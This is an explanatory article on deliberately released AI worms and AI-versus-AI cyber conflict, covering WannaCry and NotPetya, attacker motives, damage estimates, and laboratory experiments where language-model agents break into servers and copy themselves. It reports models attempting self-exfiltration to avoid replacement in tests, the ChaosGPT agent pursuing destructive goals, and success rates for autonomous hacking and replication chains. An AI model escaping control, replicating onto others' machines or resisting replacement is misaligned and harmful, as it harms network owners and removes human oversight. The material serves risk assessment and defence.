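# Deliberate release of malicious AI systems and AI-versus-AI cyber conflict

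## What counts as deliberately releasing a malicious AI system?

Deliberately releasing a malicious AI system means intentionally starting a harmful AI system on computer networks that its operator has no right to use. The operator may keep steering the system or give up control of it. "Malicious" describes the operator's purpose, since other people may use the same model for harmless work such as summarising invoices. The subject lies between computer security, which has dealt with self-spreading programs for decades, and AI safety, which studies, among other things, how people could lose the ability to stop an AI system.

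In a simple case, someone downloads a freely available language model, connects it to software that lets it act on other computers, and instructs it to break into machines and copy itself onto them. The model breaks into a poorly protected office server with a suitable processor and starts a second copy there, using hardware and electricity that the office pays for. By then the person who started the attack is no longer involved, and nobody approves the next target. No company can end the attack by closing a customer's account, because the copies don't depend on one.

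The system in this example is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input. The model is open-weight, which means that its maker has published the trained parameters (the weights) and anyone can run or alter it outside the maker's control. This matters for a release because the maker cannot cut off access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes experimental malware (harmful software) that contacts a commercial AI service while it runs, which the provider can disrupt by suspending the attacker's account. Malware that carried its own model would not have this weakness, but according to the report, current models were too large for that. This assessment was out of date by June 2026, when *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues,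 2026) described a worm that ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. The worm was built at the University of Toronto and confined to an isolated test network.

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Unlike a virus, it needs no existing program or file to carry it, according to IEEE, the engineers' association. Most worms get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. A botnet is a group of compromised devices that an attacker uses together, for instance to send spam or flood a website with traffic. The machines in the example above resemble a botnet, except that they also supply the computing power used to plan the attack.

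An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model to decide how to attack each new target. People sometimes also use the term for a prompt worm, which is hostile text that makes one AI agent pass the same text on to other agents. A prompt worm runs entirely inside other people's AI applications and does not copy a model.

### Fixed exploits and attacks worked out on the spot

Ordinary worms can also run unattended and pick their own victims. What is technically new about an AI worm is that it can devise its attacks after release. An ordinary worm's developer chooses its exploits in advance and builds them in, and the worm tries them on each machine it reaches. A computer with none of the flaws those exploits target is safe from the worm, whatever other flaws it has, so defenders who learn which exploits the worm carries know what to fix.

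An AI worm doesn't carry such a list. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that examines each machine, proposes a way in based on what it finds, tries it, and revises the plan if the attempt fails. It may break into two neighbouring computers through unrelated weaknesses, such as an outdated program on one and a careless setting on the other, so patching one weakness leaves the others open.

Outside experts in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) disagree about how much this reduces the value of patching. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology took the headline's view, because the worm does not depend on a single class of flaw and can switch to another when one is fixed. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University answered that the model discovers no new vulnerabilities and only chooses and orders attacks on known ones, so patching quickly, using strong passwords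 and requiring a second login factor remain good protection. The two positions are closer than they sound. As Hutchins argues, such a worm has little to exploit on a machine with no known weakness. But defenders can no longer be sure that one patch will end the outbreak, even if they install it everywhere, which has itself proved hard to do.

### The ordinary case: WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded money for their return, began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a security researcher activated a kill switch that evening, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the British public auditor. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 trusts.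 The other 46 reported disruption without infection, in some cases because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. Another 595 family doctors' practices were infected. Health officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, which it called a "broad estimate", according to ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*. There is only a rough figure for the worldwide cost. Tom Bossert, then the US president's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack "cost billions" in a Wall Street Journal article blaming North Korea, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

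WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March 2017, two months before the outbreak, according to *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The health service's own IT body had sent out critical alerts in March and April. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was still running Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for support, and the National Audit Office notes that most of the infected devices were supported but unpatched. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch.

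The attacker did not choose the health service as a target. At a White House briefing in December 2017, Bossert called the attack reckless and attributed the pattern of damage to the quality of the victims' defences much more than to the attacker's intentions. Anyone who releases something that spreads by itself chooses when and how to release it, but where it does damage depends largely on which systems are poorly secured.

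NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers, whom the US government identified as the Russian military, had planted a back door in a Ukrainian tax accounting program, and the malware reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It displayed a ransom demand, but CISA's analysts found no link between the encryption key and the victim's identity, so even victims who paid might never have recovered their files. The analysts judged it closer to destructive malware than to ransomware.

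NotPetya used the same exploit as WannaCry, and the same patch blocked that exploit. But NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, which worked better in most cases. Guan and colleagues write that patching a worm's finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. That is too simple for NotPetya, which could use passwords from one unpatched computer to reach patched ones. NotPetya still differed from an AI worm because its methods, passwords included, were few and fixed. Analysts who had taken apart one copy could publish instructions that held for all of them. No such instructions can cover an AI worm's copies, since each may do something different.

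NotPetya's financial damage is better documented than WannaCry's, though less firmly than the usual figure suggests. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, collected the costs that eight listed companies reported. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, the delivery firm FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million; the eight together lost about $1.8 billion. The study conservatively estimated that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits, so most of the harm in its data fell on firms whose suppliers had stopped working.

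A White House statement called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", and Guan and colleagues repeat the common estimate that it cost more than $10 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative added up publicly reported losses and got $4.9 billion. That total includes $1 billion for FedEx, whereas Crosignani and colleagues put FedEx's loss at $400 million. The exact cost is not known, but an estimate on the order of $10 billion is reasonable.

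### Four situations that are easy to confuse

In the mildest case, a criminal asks a chatbot for help. The model explains a published vulnerability or writes part of a hacking tool, but the criminal carries out the attack, and it stops if they stop typing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents such use by criminal and state-linked groups, along with underground markets for ready-made AI tools.

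An agent can also attack under human supervision, executing most of the steps while a person sets the direction and intervenes at certain points. The same report cites a November 2025 case in which an AI developer found an intruder using its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people involved only at critical decisions.

An operator releases a malicious AI system by giving it an aim, perhaps with some limits, and letting it run unattended. From then on, it can attack new victims without any human decision. The AI worm is the clearest example, but an agent that attacks from one place without copying itself would also qualify.

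Finally, a system may escape without anyone intending it, for instance by copying itself from its developer's computers to avoid being replaced. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate threat from people deliberately deploying AI worms, and points to additional barriers. An escaping frontier model would have to copy out or recreate its own weights and then find hardware powerful enough to run them, whereas a person planning a release can start with a model that is free to download. It is also uncertain whether a model would have a motive to escape, whereas a human attacker can supply one in a short instruction. Models have tried to copy themselves out in controlled tests, but typically under conditions that prompted it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported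 no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

A deliberate release and an accidental escape can look the same afterwards. A rogue AI is an AI system acting harmfully that no person or organisation controls, which covers both a worm abandoned by its operator and one that escaped from a laboratory. (Air and colleagues use "rogue" more narrowly, for agents acting on their own initiative.) Whether the release was deliberate still matters for prevention, because deterrence and criminal law can influence someone considering a release but have no obvious effect on accidents.

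The line between a supervised attack and a release is much less clear. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to security tools. At level 2, the AI helps with planning and a human executes; at level 5, it handles every security task in all conditions without human intervention. In mid-2025, the paper placed most real tools in the middle and called level 5 an aspiration. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions from September 2026, still notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. But an attack can run unsupervised without reaching level 5, because a worm can fail against most machines and still succeed against a few.

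*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within limits set by a state, selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, without real-time human approval of each engagement. If a person authorises every action against every target, the system falls outside the definition. The restriction to states is too narrow here, since criminals and lone individuals can also release malicious systems, but the approval test is useful. Little of this depends on language models as such, since the state operations examined in the paper include Stuxnet, from 2010.

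Some operations will be hard to classify under that test. An operator may approve a hundred actions at once without reading them, or supervise for a week and then lose interest. Two of the measures of human control that Nayak and colleagues propose help with such cases. The first is whether the operator can abort the operation at any moment, only through a channel that may fail, or not at all. The second is how much time passes between an action becoming visible to the operator and becoming irreversible, from none to several hours. They describe their numerical scores as illustrative, but the distinction between the two measures is sound, because an attacker who has a working stop command but no time to use it has, for practical purposes, already released the system.

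### When the defender is an AI system too

Defenders face the same shortage of time. In an AI-versus-AI cyber conflict, AI systems run both the attack and the defence, too fast for people to follow each step. On the office network from the first example, a defending agent might detect the infected server probing other machines, cut it off and change the passwords stored on it. When the attacking agent finds that a login no longer works, it looks for another route, and the defending agent responds again. People choose the aims of both systems and decide beforehand what the defending agent may shut down without asking, then read the record afterwards.

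In experiments by Air and colleagues, each act of breaking in and copying took 30 to 60 minutes. Organisations typically need ten days to detect an intruder, according to 2024 figures they cite from the security firm Mandiant. Ten days would leave time for at least 240 such steps in a row, provided the worm kept finding suitable machines. Requiring human approval for every countermeasure delays the defender's response, but without that requirement the defender's own system acts unattended and could disconnect a hospital's computers by mistake.

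## Who would release one, and would they give up control of it?

An attacker who leaves an AI system to run unattended takes a risk similar to the defender's, since the system may hit targets that its operator would have spared. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone demanding a ransom has to stay reachable and collect the money, while someone who only wants to wreck computers can start the system and leave it running.

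In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy gave an early list of who might build a harmful AI on purpose. They pointed out that security researchers routinely publish attacks so that others can defend against them, but that nobody had done the same for malevolent AI. Their list includes armies, governments, companies, criminals, doomsday cults, people who want a place in history, and unethical safety researchers hoping to justify their own funding. They showed that motives are easy to find, but did not estimate how many such people there are or what they could afford.

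Past worms give some idea of who might release a malicious AI system. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. A quarter of the attackers clearly wanted money. Another quarter may have wanted widespread destruction, and a smaller share targeted a particular country or company. For about 30 per cent, the motive is unknown.

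### What different attackers want

Vandals have the least to lose from an uncontrolled system, because uncontrolled spread is what they want to achieve. The man who released ILOVEYOU, a worm that reached some 50 million computers in 2000 and corrupted documents on them, apparently wanted to prove his hacking skill, and investigators suspected the same of Sasser's author in 2004. Vandals usually work alone, with at most a few thousand dollars, but these worms took little work. Calleja and colleagues, whose 2018 estimates Halstead and Righetti cite, put it at two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU and two person-months for Sasser. Attacks of this kind became rare after about 2005, when email filters and automatic updates had made them much harder, though there is no sign that people lost interest in them.

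Professional criminals have more reason for caution. A gang may have ten experienced people and up to $1 million for an operation. A worm would reach more victims than a targeted break-in, but negotiating with thousands of small victims is a lot of work, and widespread damage attracts the police. A Ukrainian group released the Conficker worm in 2008 to build a botnet, and it infected about 10 million computers. The worm attracted so much attention that the group never used the botnet for a major attack. Criminals also depend on governments that leave them alone. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it made arrests over the attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline after a diplomatic row with the United States, even though the attack did not use a worm.

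A self-spreading agent could still be useful to a criminal who keeps some control over it. Air and colleagues suggest that criminal and state-linked groups might use such agents to keep their access to a network while its defenders try to clean it. The copies would spread by themselves, but their operator would want to keep giving them orders.

States have far larger resources. The leading cyber powers can put up to about 1,000 specialists and $1 billion into a single operation. States mostly use these resources for espionage, which other governments tolerate far more than destruction. When they do attack, they tend to set limits. Stuxnet, the US-Israeli worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, activated its payload only where it found a particular type of industrial control system. War weakens this restraint, and armed forces have an interest in cyber agents, but commanders have little use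 for agents that don't follow orders.

North Korea is the most worrying exception, according to Halstead and Righetti. Sanctions give it a reason to steal, and it has few internet-facing computers for a worm to hit. Yet targeted attacks have earned it far more than WannaCry did. WannaCry's payment addresses received about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

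No terrorist group is known to have launched a major data-destroying worm. The best-resourced groups might be as capable as a criminal gang, and the threat of prison may not deter them. But a group with a political cause could lose supporters if its worm damaged their computers, which a worm cannot easily distinguish from the enemy's.

That objection does not apply to someone who wants a catastrophe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. They argue that AI agents add a new danger because they can keep pursuing a harmful goal by themselves, unlike a weapon that someone has to keep using. They also point to technologists who regard the replacement of humanity by AI as natural or even desirable, and who might release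 a dangerous system out of conviction. Holding that opinion is very different from releasing malware, and none of these technologists is known to have done so. But the cult shows that people with apocalyptic aims can organise and obtain weapons.

### ChaosGPT

Someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity almost as soon as agents became available. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let OpenAI's language models divide a goal into steps and work through them. The user gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also turned on a mode that let the program run without asking for approval before each step.

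ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet hydrogen bomb Tsar Bomba, and posted about it on Twitter. It tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined to help. Twitter later suspended the account.

ChaosGPT failed because it had no way to act on its goals. It could search, write files and post messages, but the models of the time soon lost track of long tasks. It also ran on OpenAI's paid service, so the company could have cut it off. Hendrycks and colleagues called the episode a warning and listed what the agent lacked: long-term planning, the ability to hack computers, and the ability to survive and spread. In experiments by Air and colleagues, open-weight models have since broken into deliberately vulnerable servers and copied themselves onto them.

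The user may well have been joking, but a joke like this becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough, and the person making it may not notice when the agent has become that capable.

### The case for keeping control, and the replies

The main argument against expecting a release is that most attackers want control, payment or secrecy, and a self-spreading system threatens all three. Secrecy lets an attacker keep using an exploit. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, the exploit later built into WannaCry, for at least five years before hackers stole and published it. Putting such an exploit in a worm exposes it to defenders around the world, so software makers can fix the flaw. The worm may also damage systems its owner meant to spare. NotPetya's developers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it still hit Russian companies. Russia does not appear to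 have released another worm since.

This is a good description of organised attackers, and it explains why they have released so few destructive worms. It is much weaker as a prediction about everyone, because one reckless person is enough to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate from their survey that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. If only one in 200,000 of them would release a destructive worm in a given year, that is still five people on average. If the hackers decide independently, the chance that nobody releases one is below 1 per cent.

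Cost also matters, because people need less motive to do something cheap. The smaller models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues run on a single data-centre processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A worm that runs on its victims' machines would need a rented processor only briefly. These prices don't reflect the difficulty of finding suitable victims, but ILOVEYOU and Sasser show that people will release a worm for very little gain when it takes only a few weeks' work.

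An attacker may also lose control without choosing to. Conficker spread further than its makers wanted, and NotPetya crossed the borders its makers had tried to set. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found WannaCry's kill switch, suspects that the worm escaped before its makers meant to release it, because the code contained so many mistakes. The author of Melissa, a 1999 email worm, said that the damage was an accident, but this is weaker evidence because he had an obvious reason to say so. Still, professionals and states built some of the worms that went wrong. An AI worm would be harder to predict because it would choose its own attacks.

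Most attackers would try to keep control, though some of them would fail, and a few attackers would not try at all. This last group has mattered little until now because people willing to release a destructive worm have rarely been able to build a good one. The GovAI report discusses what would happen if AI removed that obstacle.

### From a capability test to a damage estimate

AI companies test whether their models can find vulnerabilities and write exploits, but the tests do not measure how much damage an attack would cause. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from one kind of attack, a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on a large number of computers. In their scenario, AI helps someone build the worm but plays no part after release. They exclude worms that can change their own code as they spread, so their figures do not cover AI worms.

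They first looked for the hardest step and settled on obtaining what they call an elite exploit. It works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code with administrator privileges or higher, and affects software on more than 10 million systems. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for one. The best evidence that a lack of these exploits holds attackers back comes from 2017. The NSA had reportedly spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, but within a month of its publication North Korea had released WannaCry, and NotPetya followed six weeks later. The dataset contains no other major worm after 2008.

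The same events show that obtaining the exploit is not the only obstacle. Anyone could download EternalBlue, and many hobbyists presumably wanted to use it, yet only states turned it into a major destructive worm before most users had installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this, but they expect a model that can write elite exploits to be good at the remaining programming too. That is plausible, but their report doesn't test it.

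They then sorted attackers into five classes by resources. For each class, they estimated whether its members could build such a worm and whether at least one would want to release it in a given year. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The middle estimates for willingness were as follows:

| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
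|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal, terrorist and industrial-espionage groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agreed about individuals, and the sharpest disagreement was over organised groups. The low estimate for groups is based on the period from 1998 to 2008, when criminal gangs were very probably able to release worms, but none is known to have released one expecting national or global damage. That seems a sound reason to doubt the forecasters' 90 per cent, though it is weaker evidence about terrorists, who may not have had the skills at the time.

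For each class, the probability of an attack, *p*, is the chance of being able to attack times the chance of being willing. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅). Multiplying this by the cost of an attack gives the expected damage. For example, a 20 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected damage of $2 billion. Halstead and Righetti calculate the expected damage once for the world as it is and once for a world with better AI, and attribute the difference to AI.

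The authors ran simulations over wide ranges of values, but a rough calculation from the middle estimates shows how much the risk depends on willingness. Without better AI, the chance of a major worm each year is about 4 per cent using the authors' figures, 26 per cent using the forecasters' and 38 per cent using the experts'. There were two such worms between 2009 and 2025, which suggests a yearly chance of about 13 per cent.

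For the world with better AI, they imagined a test showing that a quarter of professional hackers, each working alone with access to the best models, can produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed the model was open-weight and had no safeguards. They put the cost of an attack at between $1 billion and $150 billion. The lower end is close to their estimate for WannaCry, and the upper end comes from scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's.

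### The results and their weaknesses

Under these assumptions, better AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Survey respondents also directly estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. With better AI, the median expert's estimate was 41 per cent, 3.5 times the figure without it, and the median forecaster's tripled to 15 per cent. Respondents explained that AI would remove the main obstacle for individual hackers, who are numerous and less restrained than states.

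Estimates of total annual damage from all such worms were higher still, rising from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median forecaster. Halstead and Righetti do not believe the starting figures, since the historical average is about $1 billion a year. The three- to fivefold increase is more believable than the dollar amounts, but it comes from the same few people. Eight experts took part in the first round and four in the second, which produced the willingness figures above. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

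The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which fits badly with a scenario in which only a quarter of at least 10,000 hackers have a skill. The authors say they should probably have included the number of attackers as a separate factor. The sum also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, which the authors discuss separately. They expect the risk to rise for the first two weeks to three months after a more capable AI model comes out, while users are still installing patches, but are unsure about the longer term.

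Halstead and Righetti conclude that companies should test whether a model can write elite exploits and consider safeguards if it can. This conclusion does not depend on precise numbers, because even the low end of their estimate is $1 billion in harm a year, the threshold for a catastrophe in California's AI safety law. The survey is less useful for choosing among safeguards. The typical respondent thought that keeping models behind a company's own service, or giving defenders four months' early access, would reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

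### What newer models have changed

The survey ended in January 2026, when models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

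These results came earlier than the survey had forecast. The median expert had expected AI to reach the hypothetical test result in 2031 or 2032, and the median forecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates too late. They do not think the threshold had been met when they wrote, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations and no version without strong safeguards was public. They say an open-weight model of the same ability might meet it.

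They also write that models cannot yet develop elite exploits, but their own account of Mythos makes this doubtful. One of Mythos's attacks, on the FreeBSD operating system, met every condition except the number of computers affected. Their description of public access is also out of date. They report that Anthropic suspended Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, after a US export-control order in June 2026. The company released a newer version that November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

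Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm did not depend on an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti mention that a worm might combine weaker exploits instead, and warn that such worms could become dangerous before AI can write elite exploits. A company that tested only whether its models could write elite exploits could therefore miss a model that was already good enough to run an AI worm.

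## Can an AI system break into computers and copy itself without an operator?

AI systems have done this under laboratory conditions. In May 2026, a freely downloadable language model started on a rented computer in Canada, broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there, and continued through Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had left each server undefended, with an easily exploited flaw and a processor able to run the model. How well such a result applies to a real release depends on how much of the work the researchers did in advance, and each experiment so far has left out a different part of that work.

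To spread without an operator, an AI system has to get into a computer, gain enough control to install software, find computing power for its model and start a working copy, which then has to repeat the process. If any step fails, the spread from that machine stops, however good the system is at the others. The success rates therefore multiply, so a system that succeeds at each of the four steps 80 per cent of the time completes all of them only about 41 per cent of the time. When Air and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it gained full control of its target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two.

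### Testing the links separately

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running without people regaining control of it. The institute used simulated environments, with tasks such as opening a cloud-computing account or copying a model out of a protected server. It did not test the whole sequence. It reasoned that a model would probably need to be able to do every part to complete the sequence, and might still fail to combine them.

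The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scores measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts scores above 50 per cent. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues cite later figures from the institute, in which success at self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

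The models failed completely at one task, getting past the identity check that banks and similar services require. They also struggled with realistic protections against stealing weights, and with setting up copies that would keep running. The first two obstacles hardly matter for a deliberate release. Someone who starts with an open-weight model already has the weights, and a worm that takes over its victims' processors doesn't need a bank account, though it still has to install a working copy.

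For *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built 32 AI systems on different models and gave each one ten attempts to create a running copy of itself on another virtual machine. The target had only basic software, so the system had to work out what was missing and install it. A copy counted only if it responded to requests and could keep running without the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded.

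Larger models generally succeeded more often. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. But Air and colleagues cite a 70 per cent success rate from the same study for a model with 32 billion, so size is only a rough guide. Pan and colleagues mostly chose open-weight models, because a copy that still relied on a company's servers would not be independent.

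The Fudan systems already had access to the target machine, so they did not have to break in. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of an earlier paper by the same group, accepts that the systems could copy themselves and adapt when something went wrong, but notes that they did not meet the stricter standard for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The same applies to the later tests, which showed that fairly small models could install themselves but did not show whether a model could first obtain a computer that its operator had no right to use.

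### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also required the agent to break into the target computer. They built four web applications, each with one easy vulnerability of a different common type, and ran more than 1,000 experiments. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and copy a model there, but it had to find the vulnerability itself. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

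The commercial models in these tests did not copy themselves. The agent could not reach the weights of Claude and GPT models, which stay on their makers' servers, so the researchers gave it the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to install. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, each time leaving behind a working Qwen model. Qwen would then have had to carry out the next break-in, and it succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own runs against the same server.

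The following results are for the first of the four applications and exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the hacking | Weights copied | Gained full control | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
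| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Nearly all the improvement among the Claude models was in the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 could already take over this server every time. Over the next nine months, the models got better at moving a very large file, installing the software to run it and getting it working. OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 never produced a working copy in 47 runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 (33 per cent).

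GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B have the same score, but the comparison is loose. With so few runs, either model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent, and the researchers organised the work differently for commercial and open-weight models. It is still striking that a model which runs on one data-centre processor came close to a leading commercial model.

Refusals also affect the comparison. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures would reduce its success rate to about 15 per cent. That figure better reflects how often someone trying to misuse OpenAI's service would succeed, though the refusals were inconsistent. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

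The researchers tested whether a copy could continue the attack by starting new runs from machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, against different flaws. Combined with the 19 per cent success rate at the first step, these results imply that about one chain in a thousand would be completed if each copy had a single attempt, and more if copies could keep trying.

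The chain from Canada to India used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, and the model itself started each new copy on its next attack. The chain exploited three different flaws, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it. This is the clearest demonstration so far of the whole process repeating, but it is a single demonstration without a success rate, and the researchers had configured each machine so that the next victim was always at the expected address.

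Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were unusually easy in other ways. Each application stored login details for the underlying server, which real web applications rarely do, and none had the monitoring or filtering that a company would normally use. They think the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding suitable victims, which their experiments did not test. A victim must be reachable, have a flaw the model can exploit and have a powerful processor.

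The size of the model file is a further obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, or about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Defenders might notice the transfer, or the sudden heavy processor use afterwards. Such traffic would stand out in an ordinary office, but less so at a company that develops AI, where people move large models every day. In some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. A more capable attacker also does not always need a larger file, since Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a model more than four times its size.

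### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested, on a small network, whether a worm could find its own victims, a step that Air and colleagues had left out. They started the worm on one machine in an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and simulated smart devices. They gave it no information about the network or its flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor.

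On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws per run, gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and started copies on 20.4. It went through about five generations of copies per run, and seven at most. It therefore took control of 70 per cent of the network and copied itself to 62 per cent. Guan and colleagues also report 62 per cent for copies, but they write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, which is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws found.

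Despite these totals, individual attacks often failed. The worm found the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts, but only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. Once it controlled a machine, it started a copy of itself 88 per cent of the time, using ready-made installation tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied similar figures and estimated that a complete attack succeeded about 37 per cent of the time.

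The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different infected machine. After a week, an average of more than twelve machines still had no copy. If every attempt had an independent 37 per cent chance, five attempts would be enough to succeed nine times out of ten, so some machines were evidently much harder to infect than others. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. This seems right, because their model was weak at programming by the standards of late 2026.

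Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received the public information about them while it was running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent). This doesn't mean that it discovered anything, as it had published instructions for exploiting two of the flaws. But a worm that can use new information while spreading could exploit new flaws without waiting for its author to update it. Human attackers can also be quick, and one of the three flaws came under real attack within ten hours of its publication.

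The experiment provides weaker evidence about computing power. Only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with a powerful processor, and the worm did not run its own model even on those during the seven-day runs. The researchers had too few processors to equip 15 networks at once, so every copy used a shared pool of 30 processors outside the simulated network. The 20.4 copies were therefore copies of the agent program, and they relied on models that the researchers kept running.

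Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator access to machines with suitable processors and asking it to install and run the model there. It succeeded in 69 per cent of 32 attempts, compared with 94 per cent for copies that could use the shared pool. The results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the Toronto worm never took over a processor and used it to attack the next machine in one continuous run. The Palisade model did, but against easier targets whose addresses it already knew. No experiment has yet combined the Toronto worm's search for victims with the Palisade model's ability to keep attacking from processors it has taken over.

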